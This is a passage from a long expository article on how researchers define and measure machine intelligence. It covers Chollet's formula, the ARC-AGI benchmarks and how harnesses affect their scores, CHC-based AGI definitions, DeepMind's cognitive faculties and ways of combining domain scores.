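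Chollet also uses this to answer an old complaint about critics of AI, that they move the goalposts by denying that a machine is really thinking whenever it masters something that seemed to require thought. He thinks the complaint confuses intelligence with its product. The researchers displayed intelligence when they wrote the chess program, and the program is a product of that intelligence.

François Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. He wanted mainly to give researchers a useful target, and didn't claim that this was the only correct definition.

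### Chollet's definition term by term

Chollet separates the system that learns from the program it produces. For example, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the network it trains for one game is a "skill program". During training, the task presents a situation, the current skill program responds, and the system uses the feedback to produce a better program. The last program is then frozen and tested on new situations without any further input from the system. Its skill is its average total score over all possible runs of this evaluation.

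Freezing the system is only a way to measure what it has achieved so far. Chollet warned against thinking of this as a school exam, because people keep adapting during an exam. In his scheme, an exam would be part of the training phase, with the feedback left blank.

The scope is the set of tasks over which one measures intelligence. For each task $T$, the examiner chooses a skill threshold $\theta_T$, above which the task counts as solved, and a value $\omega_T$ for solving it. Chollet accepted that these values are subjective. He thought that people can at present meaningfully study only the scope of tasks relevant to humans, so he rejected Legg and Hutter's aim of a single absolute scale.

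The other terms use Kolmogorov complexity, which Chollet writes as $H$, and a relative version, $H(a \mid b)$, which is the length of the shortest program that produces $a$ from the input $b$. If $b$ contains most of $a$, this length is small.

Priors are the relevant knowledge in the system before training starts. Let $S$ be the shortest skill program that solves the task, and $I_0$ the initial system. Then

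$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid I_0)}{H(S)}$$

If $S$ is 1,000 bits long and the initial system contains all but 100 bits of it, $P$ is 0.9. Even a large amount of knowledge unrelated to the task adds almost nothing to $P$.

Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. At each step, Chollet compares how much of the solution is missing with and without the new data:

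$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \left[ H(S \mid I_t) - H(S \mid I_t, d_t) \right]$$

Here $I_t$ is the system at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the data it receives. Experience excludes noise and anything the system has already learned. Suppose a fast learner gets all it needs from the first ten steps of a hundred-step course, while a slow learner needs all hundred. The last ninety steps add only to the slow learner's experience, even if both complete the course.

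Generalisation difficulty measures how different the test is from the training. Let $R$ be the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training. Then

$$G = \frac{H(S \mid R, I_0)}{H(S)}$$

$G$ is the fraction of the solution still missing given $R$ and the initial system. If $R$ also passes the test, $G$ is zero because the task requires no adaptation.

The shortest program that fits the training data can fail the test, even though Occam's razor favours short explanations. Chollet gives an example with labelled points on a line. In training, the point at −0.75 is false and the point at 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if greater than zero", but it mislabels the test point at −0.1, which is true. A program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets this right, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the true point and 0.65 from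 the false one. This program is longer, but it keeps information that turned out to be useful later. A different test point could have favoured the shorter rule.

Chollet combines the terms as follows, writing the probability of each possible course of training $C$ as $p_C$:

$$\text{Intelligence} = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{G}{P + E} \right]$$

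The inner sum includes only the courses of training that lead the system to solve the task. Suppose three systems solve a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. One is a specialist that started with most of the solution. The other two are learners that started with little of it, and one needed more than twice as much experience as the other.

| System | Priors $P$ | Experience $E$ | Difficulty $G$ | $G/(P+E)$ |
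|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fast learner | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Slow learner | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

All three can solve the task, but the fast learner scores about thirteen times as high as the specialist. A system that started with the whole solution would face zero difficulty and score zero. Unlike average reward on a small set of tasks, the definition therefore distinguishes the learner from an agent whose designer supplied the answers.

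How much breadth affects a system's score depends on which tasks are in scope. If the examiner uses the same tasks for every system, any task a system can't learn counts as zero and lowers its average. If each system is measured only on tasks it can learn, a very narrow system can score as well as a broad one.

### Which terms can be computed

An examiner can estimate skill by running the program many times and estimate the probabilities $p_C$ by repeating the training. The examiner chooses the thresholds and values, so they need no calculation.

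Priors ($P$), experience ($E$) and generalisation difficulty can't be computed exactly, because they all depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. They also require the shortest program that solves the task, which is usually unknown. Compression software doesn't help much, because it only gives upper bounds on program lengths. $P$ and $E$ depend on the difference between two lengths, and upper bounds on each don't determine that difference.

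The formula also doesn't separate knowledge about the world, such as the fact that objects don't vanish, from general learning strategies. Chollet wanted to control only for the knowledge, because he thought the strategies were what intelligence is. But $P$ treats the whole initial system, including its method of learning, as one object, so any information about the solution in that method counts as a prior like any other.

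### Adaptation with limited resources

Chollet's formula lowers a system's score for the experience it uses but not for its computing time, so a system could compute for any length of time after each example without lowering its score. Pei Wang, an AI researcher who has worked on general-purpose reasoning systems since the 1990s, considers limits on computing time essential. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. This means that the system has finite computing power, works in real time, and has to accept tasks that its designer didn't anticipate.

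Wang's definition gives very different results from Legg and Hutter's. AIXI ranks highest on their scale, but it doesn't meet Wang's conditions because it needs unlimited computing power. An ordinary sorting program doesn't meet them either, because its designer gave it everything it needs to sort any list. Wang's definition fits the everyday sense of intelligence as coping when one doesn't know enough, but it doesn't include a formula for comparing two systems that both meet the conditions.

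Michael Timothy Bennett, who also defines intelligence in terms of adaptation, has developed this approach mathematically. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), he argued that when several rules fit limited data, a system should choose the "weakest", the one compatible with the largest number of possible cases. He proved that if all tasks are equally likely, no other criterion does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. In experiments with binary arithmetic, the weakest rules generalised between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest ones.

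Bennett and Chollet agree that the shortest rule doesn't always generalise best. But Bennett's proof relies on giving all tasks equal weight, whereas Legg and Hutter give simple tasks more. If simple tasks are more common, his proof doesn't rule out a criterion that does better than weakness on average. His experiments only test binary arithmetic, a very small part of what an agent might need to learn.

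Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, proposed a goal for the field instead of a formula. A system has Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence if it can learn to outperform humans at anything important that humans do, and can also learn to do useful things that humans can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. They argued that no agent is truly general, and that AI should specialise, because a system that spreads finite energy over unlimited tasks will have almost none for each.

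On these grounds, they rejected Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable and Chollet's as inconsistent, because Chollet calls human intelligence general while conceding that it is general only in a limited sense. The objection to Chollet is mostly about the word "general", and his formula would be the same without it. The objection to Legg and Hutter is more substantial, but it applies more to a goal than to a measure, because a scale can be useful even if nothing can reach the top of it.

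Goldfeder and colleagues also claimed that definitions based on learning are easier to assess, since a definition based on performance needs an endless supply of benchmarks. But speed of adaptation also has to be measured on tasks, and those tasks have to be new every time. The proposal drops the term in Chollet's definition that accounts for prior knowledge, so it can't distinguish fast learning from knowing the answers already. The steady agent, for example, reached 75% accuracy at once because it already knew most of the answers. The proposal also keeps the subjective part of Chollet's definition, because somebody has to decide which tasks are important, just as somebody has to choose Chollet's values.

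Another recent proposal is to count how much help a system gets from its developers. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, calls a system adaptive to the extent that it performs competitively on diverse tasks without hyperparameters, which are settings that a person chooses, such as how fast a network learns. Such settings matter in practice. For example, researchers tuned the Q-learning program before comparing it with people. Settings can be counted, unlike Chollet's priors. But a simple count treats a setting that hardly matters the same as one that determines success, and it ignores the knowledge a system gets from its training data. Kriuk acknowledges that no system without such settings exists yet.

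### Problems in which learning never ends

None of these definitions specifies when an agent should stop learning. Chollet's scheme has a training phase that ends, and for simplicity he assumed that a system starts afresh on each task. Abel and colleagues defined the opposite case in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They treat a learning agent as searching through a set of fixed behaviours. The agent stops learning if it eventually settles on one of them permanently. A problem is a continual learning problem if the best agents never settle.

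If the fixed behaviours in the coin game are "always guess 0", "always guess 1" and "always guess 2", the game isn't a continual problem when the bias is constant, because the best agents find the right guess and stay with it. If the bias keeps switching, the best agents keep changing their guess, so the problem is continual. But this depends on which behaviours are in the initial set. If it included "keep a tally of recent tosses and guess accordingly", an agent could settle on that behaviour and count as having stopped learning, although its guesses would still change.

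### How the ARC-AGI tasks stand in for the definition

Since nobody can calculate his formula, Chollet designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The rule might be that objects fall as if pulled by gravity, or that everything disappears except the largest shape. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), the grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and each puzzle usually has two to six examples.

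The design tries to hold constant the terms that nobody can compute. To limit differences in priors, the puzzles should require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after. This includes the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes, that some objects pursue goals, that small numbers can be added and compared, and that things have shapes and positions. The puzzles use no words or learned symbols such as arrows. Each puzzle provides only a few examples, to limit experience. Every puzzle has a different rule, and developers don't see the puzzles used for the official scores, to make generalisation necessary.

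If all this works, the percentage of puzzles solved is a reasonable substitute for the formula. But the percentage still measures skill, and it indicates intelligence only if the test-takers have similar priors and experience. Chollet said that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Taken literally, that would exclude every large language model, since they all learn from vast amounts of text.

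Small specialised models show why the condition matters. Cognizant, a technology company, reported that a model with 75 million parameters solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. The model is tiny by current standards, and training and testing it took just over four hours on a single chip. Its designers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the model and trained it only on ARC data, including altered copies of the examples. The same approach solved about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version. This fall would be expected if much of the original score came from priors and practice that suited one set of puzzles, but the second set's greater difficulty could also explain much of it.

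In the ARC-AGI-2 competition run by ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation behind the tests, the winning score on private puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The winning team's organisation gives the same winning score in its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, and says that the system worked without internet access.

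### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

The grid puzzles in the first two versions of ARC-AGI give the test-taker all the evidence at once. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* page describes these versions as tests of "passive fluid intelligence". ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is a set of simple games without instructions. The player has to experiment to discover the rules and the goal, then plan how to win. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that developers can't train a model to memorise them.

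The score depends on whether the agent completes a level and how many actions it takes. ARC Prize has people play the same games for comparison. The scoring rule it published at the launch divides the human number of actions by the agent's number and squares the result. If the human number is 10 and the agent takes 20 actions, it gets 25% for the level. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. A very low score can therefore mean that an agent failed nearly every level or completed many of them using far more actions than people did.

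Counting actions is the closest any ARC test has come to measuring efficiency in learning. An agent that has to try every button before it understands a game gets a lower score than one that works out the rule after three moves. However, actions only approximate what Chollet means by experience. His formula ignores uninformative data, whereas a wasted action lowers the score as much as a useful one. The count also includes moves an agent makes after it has understood the game, so it combines how fast the agent learned with how short a route it then took.

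ARC Prize initially reported that the best model scored 0.37%, and changed the figure to 0.50% when it revised its paper in April. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%. Scores then rose quickly. In the table below, the standard setup is the one ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and the provider's setup uses the company's own method of managing what the model retains between actions.

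| Reported in | Model | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, revised in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

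The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores from Faisal. OpenAI itself ran the test that produced the 38.3% score. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The average reduction was 51.7% per level, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

### Which system does the score describe?

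A language model plays a game through software called a harness, which passes it the current state of the game, sends its chosen action back, and determines what else the model sees before the next move. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model can write notes and carry them forward. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it becomes too long.

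The two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, actually come from different levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much the model works through before it answers. ARC Prize also published scores and total costs at matching levels:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
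| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The gap is about 36 percentage points at maximum effort and about 60 at medium. Extra effort makes almost no difference to the score with the adapter but raises it substantially in the standard harness, perhaps because the model there has to reconstruct more of its earlier reasoning before each move. More effort also costs less in total, because the model finishes the games in fewer actions.

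*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher of one model's two scores to the harness. The lower score also depended on a harness, the standard one, so neither score measures the model alone. In Chollet's definition, the intelligent system includes its internal state and its method of updating that state. Two harnesses that preserve different information between moves therefore produce two different systems, even if the model inside them is identical.

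A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only a notepad would also do badly at an unfamiliar game, but few people would take that as a measure of their intelligence. This is a reason to prefer the higher score for judging what the system can do when people use it.

But a harness can also contain help with the test itself. A programmer could write one that lists the usual kinds of game and suggests how to explore each, and the extra points would then come from the programmer's knowledge. Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, made this distinction after OpenAI published its own result for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that the provider offered to all its customers and hadn't developed for ARC-AGI-3. In terms of his definition, a harness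 built for the test adds priors about the task, while a general one adds memory.

He admitted that this made comparisons between companies less equal, but thought it acceptable if everyone reported their settings and costs. These settings can change the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol scored far below Claude Opus 5 in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action, but above it in OpenAI's harness. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon is about 20 points in the standard harness and 2.5 with the adapters. Scores with the adapters are now so close to 100% that they hardly distinguish the best systems.

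Independent researchers have found other ways to get a similar benefit. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition with a method that records everything a model has seen and done and lets the model search that record with code. The usefulness of such a record suggests that losing information, as well as learning slowly, can lower a model's score in a more restrictive harness.

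### Do the scores control for priors and experience?

ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of a system's experience fairly directly: the actions it takes in the game. It doesn't measure what the system learned before the game started, which is where people and language models differ most. The hidden games prevent a model from memorising solutions, but a company can still train its models on thousands of similar games.

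Claude Opus 5 may have benefited from training on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. Its score jumped to 30.2%, which ARC Prize credited to better reasoning. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of the same kind, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

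A system that states the rules before its first move appears to learn extremely efficiently if one counts only actions. Under Chollet's formula, this behaviour would suggest that the system already had most of the solution, so its priors were high and the generalisation difficulty was low. The system would therefore score excellently on the benchmark but poorly under the definition.

Human players also bring prior knowledge to the games. Many adults have played video games for years and know that keys open doors and that coloured bars often show how much energy is left. Chollet wanted his tests to avoid tasks that people might have practised, and abstract games only partly achieve this. Comparing an agent's actions with human players' actions accounts for the difficulty of each level, but not for differences in the players' past experience.

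The score also leaves out computing. A model can generate many pages of reasoning between two actions without adding to its action count. ARC Prize makes this visible by publishing the cost of each run separately from the score. Wang would consider the omission serious, because he thinks an agent that needs unlimited resources isn't intelligent. Chollet's formula leaves out computing too, although he discusses it as a separate kind of efficiency.

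ARC Prize doesn't claim that a perfect score amounts to general intelligence. According to Live Science, its organisers note that the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. They are developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the study. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even GPT-6.2 Astra, which had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its provider's adapter.

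## Intelligence as a profile of abilities compared with people

A system that wins every game in ARC-AGI-3 but doesn't meet Epoch's standard for its employees probably lacks an ability that the games don't test. To find out what is missing, some researchers test abilities such as memory, planning and reasoning separately and compare the results with people's. Legg and Hutter saw no need to list abilities, because they expected every useful one to raise an agent's average reward. Researchers who build a profile have to choose which abilities to include, and they have mostly taken their lists from psychology.

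### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

Psychologists use factor analysis to identify separate abilities from the correlations between test results. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mentally rotating shapes and copying patterns with blocks. People who know more words usually know more facts, and people who are good at rotating shapes are usually good with blocks. If the correlations within these two pairs are stronger than those between them, two underlying abilities, one verbal and one spatial, could explain the results. Nearly all such tests also correlate positively with one another, and psychologists summarise this overlap as a single general factor, $g$.

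The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, combines over a century of this research. It places $g$ at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge, memory and speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as repeating a short list, below those. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, though they also refer readers to its critics. They report that almost all the major individual IQ tests have drawn on it since around 2000.

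Factor analysis can only find abilities in which people differ. Nearly every adult can recognise a chair or remember having had breakfast, so these abilities hardly affect the correlations between test scores. But a machine might lack them, so a list of abilities based on differences between people could omit some that a machine needs. Hendrycks and colleagues test some of these omitted abilities with easy questions, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete.

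### Ten domains worth ten points each

Hendrycks and 32 coauthors define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. One coauthor, Kevin McGrew, is a psychologist who helped develop the CHC model. They adapted the broad abilities in the CHC model into ten domains worth 10 points each. They then scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

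| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in active attention | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
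| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The definition is a list of tasks that anyone can try on a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Some tasks have a pass mark. For example, a system earns one point for science if it would get the top grade in an American high-school exam in physics, chemistry or biology, and two points if it would do so in at least two of these subjects. Induction, which means working out a rule from examples, is tested with Raven's matrices, a set of puzzles that involve completing a pattern of shapes. The system earns nothing if it scores below the human median, one point if it scores above it, and two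 if it reaches the 90th percentile. It can earn these points once with the puzzles shown as pictures and again with them described in words.

Pass marks make the scoring easy to follow but hide some differences. Visual perception, for instance, has five tasks. A system gets two points if it is proficient at one task and four if it is proficient at all five, so becoming proficient at a second, third or fourth task adds no points.

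Planning and adaptation are both part of on-the-spot reasoning, and each is worth one point out of 100. One sample planning problem is to schedule a 14-day trip with 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik, where a travel day counts for both cities. Direct flights connect London to the other two cities but don't connect those two to each other, and the traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. London therefore has to come second and Bucharest last, so the traveller is in Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. To earn the planning point, a system has to solve at least 90% of the problems in each of two benchmarks, one with trip-planning problems like this and one about stacking blocks.

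The test of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The test-taker sorts cards without knowing the rule, is told only whether each choice is right, and has to find a new rule when the old one changes without warning. Making fewer than 15 errors in total earns the point. GPT-5 got the point for planning but not for adaptation, and GPT-4 got neither.

A system that could neither plan nor adapt could therefore still score 98%. But Hendrycks and colleagues call a system AGI only if it scores 100%, so each ability is necessary even if it adds little to the total. They also point out that most complex tasks draw on several abilities at once, so planning presumably contributes to other scores. Still, adaptation counts for very little of the score, while it is nearly all of Chollet's definition.

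Long-term memory storage has much more weight. The examiner gives the system new information, then asks about it in a new session, usually after what the paper calls 48 hours' worth of experiences. The system might have to recall the hobbies of invented people, the plot of a 3,000-word story or a phone number. In other tasks, a user states a stylistic preference, such as always using the Oxford comma, and a week later the system has to follow it without being reminded. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage.

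In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The total of 57% is for GPT-5, a model from 2025, and doesn't indicate how current systems would do.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In 2023, Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which rates AI systems separately on how well they perform and how broad their abilities are. Aguilera Briones (2026) explains in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that this framework placed the leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI". No public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level that matches what most people had meant by AGI.

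The levels didn't specify how to measure a system's distance from human abilities. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) proposed a method in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Legg, who had defined universal intelligence with Hutter two decades earlier, co-authored both this paper and the one that introduced the levels. Burnell and colleagues argued that earlier tests, including Chollet's and the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, didn't cover all of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people.

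They list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The executive functions include planning, setting goals, suppressing habits and switching between tasks. They also include working memory, because it involves using information as well as keeping it.

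Burnell and colleagues describe memory by how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately. They don't divide it into short-term and long-term memory, because they think this division may be specific to the human brain. They leave speed off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware, but they recommend measuring it separately. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, give speed as much weight as reasoning.

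The procedure has three steps. First, an examiner gives the system a wide range of tasks, each designed to test a particular ability. The tasks should be "held out", meaning that developers can't see or train on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in difficulty and format, since a system might do well on multiple-choice questions, for example, for reasons unrelated to the ability.

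Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent all adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a US high-school degree). Finally, the examiner works out what percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty. The resulting profile might put a system at the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for memory. It should also include the uncertainty in each estimate, because a model can give very different answers to the same question.

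Burnell and colleagues illustrated this with three hypothetical systems and published no profile of a real one. Many of the tests don't exist yet, particularly for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

One of their hypothetical systems is above the human median in all ten faculties, and they describe it as matching at least 50% of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the system probably doesn't match half the sample in all ten at once. Suppose people's scores follow a joint normal distribution in which every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. A system exactly at the median in every faculty would then outperform half the sample in each one, but only about one person in eleven in all ten.

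### Does a human test isolate the same ability in a machine?

People have similar brains, so a task that strains one person's working memory usually strains another's for the same reason. Repeating a list of unrelated words is a good test of working memory in people, but a text editor can do it by storing the list and printing it back, and a language model can refer back to the whole conversation. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory in text, which shows that they can do the tasks but not that they have anything like the human ability.

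Counting the letter r in "raspberry" is easy for anyone who can spell, but it can be hard for a language model, which receives text in chunks that often contain several letters. The question therefore partly tests how well the model has learned which letters each chunk contains. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute some of the points GPT-4 lost in reading and writing to this kind of difficulty.

They also concede that reasoning puzzles such as Raven's matrices, which strongly predict people's results on other cognitive tests, may not do the same for AI systems. They therefore use the puzzles to measure abstract reasoning directly, not as a sign of overall intelligence, and give every domain the same weight because they don't know which matter most in a machine.

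This is a reasonable way to interpret one score, but it weakens the case for using the CHC model, whose divisions come from correlations among people's test scores. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research in which many AI capabilities correlated strongly with the amount of computing used in training. Larger models may be better at most things, which wouldn't show that their abilities divide into the same ten domains.

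A system can also use one ability to make up for another, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". For example, a developer can put weeks of documents into a model's working memory to compensate for its lack of long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this expensive and unreliable over long periods, so their memory tests require a new session and forbid external tools.

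Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. Suppose a chatbot saves notes about each conversation and reads them at the start of the next. It might do well on their memory tests but get no credit from an examiner who counts the notes as an external tool. They acknowledge that their choice makes intelligence depend on the harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Allowing tools can also change what a test measures, since a history quiz no longer tests memory if the system can search the internet. Their partial solution is to give the human participants the same tools.

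Burnell and colleagues say they measure what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. Yet they describe planning as building and pruning something like a tree of possible decisions, and say automatic pattern matching wouldn't normally count as reasoning. Both descriptions concern how a system reaches its answer, which a test score alone doesn't show.

### What an average hides

Two systems can have the same average and very different profiles. If one scores 50% in two abilities and the other scores 90% and 10%, both average 50%. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strengths cancel out severe weaknesses. He proposed using a family of means instead:

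$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, and a lower $p$ penalises uneven scores more. The formula gives the ordinary average at $p = 1$, the geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product of the scores) at $p = 0$, and the harmonic mean at $p = -1$. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. The even system gets 50% in all four cases, while the uneven one gets 50%, 30%, 18% and 10%.

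Fourati applied this to an earlier version of the OpenAI models' scores, in which GPT-5 scored 58%. His own measure is the average of $M_p$ over all $p$ from −1 to 1.

| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

The lowest score shows which ability most needs improvement, but it is the same for GPT-4 and GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is better in seven domains. Fourati rejected it because it changes only when the weakest ability does.

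Fourati's alternatives have a technical problem with zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on that number, and would rise to about 31% if the number were a thousand times larger. His combined measure is less sensitive to the choice but still depends on it.

He also argued that 24% fits better than 58% with GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% to 18%. This is weak evidence because a model's score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles.

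A more basic objection to penalising the weakest ability is that a person deaf from birth might score zero in auditory processing, which would make both the lowest score and the geometric mean zero, however well that person reasons. Burnell and colleagues note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Memory is a better example of a bottleneck, because someone who can't retain anything new will struggle with almost any long project.

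Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They said their total could mislead, since a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia because it lacks long-term memory storage. They also accepted that other weights could be reasonable, and they advised publishing the whole profile along with the total. Burnell and colleagues don't propose a total.

### People as the yardstick

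Legg and Hutter rejected scores relative to a population because the population of machines keeps changing. Comparing machines with a fixed sample of people avoids this problem, since a system's percentile doesn't fall when a better system appears. But percentiles can't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone in the sample, so a pocket calculator and a supercomputer have the same percentile for arithmetic. Hendrycks and colleagues already give GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, so no later model can score higher in that subject.

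A list of human abilities can also omit abilities that only machines have. Burnell and colleagues mention perceiving the surroundings by laser and taking in text directly, without seeing or hearing it. They describe their list as a starting point and expect to revise it as systems develop more such abilities.

They defend the yardstick mainly by arguing that matching every human cognitive ability would be a historic milestone and make many applications possible. Hendrycks and colleagues add that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. These are good reasons to use people as the yardstick when the question is whether a machine can do what people can, but they don't justify using people to rank two systems that both outperform everyone, or to compare a chess program with a dog.

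The choice of people also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that their standard represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas, not just someone with a college degree. Scoring 100% requires top exam grades, competition-level algebra and a score in the top tenth on Raven's matrices. The paper's examples are in English, and some assume knowledge of American culture.

It is also unclear how much a low score in one faculty matters outside the test. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, but say researchers still need to demonstrate links of this kind. They recommend testing a system on the work it will do before using it.

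### GPT-6 Astra under several definitions

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left users to decide whether the model met the definition. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then declared that AGI had arrived.

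A week after the release, the AGI Society, which promotes research on general intelligence, compared the model against tests that researchers had proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang had defined AGI or specified a test for it, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

Alan Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine can converse like a person, and the AGI Society cites evidence from earlier GPT models for this test. Other proposed tests involve making coffee, studying at a university or doing a paid job. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality.

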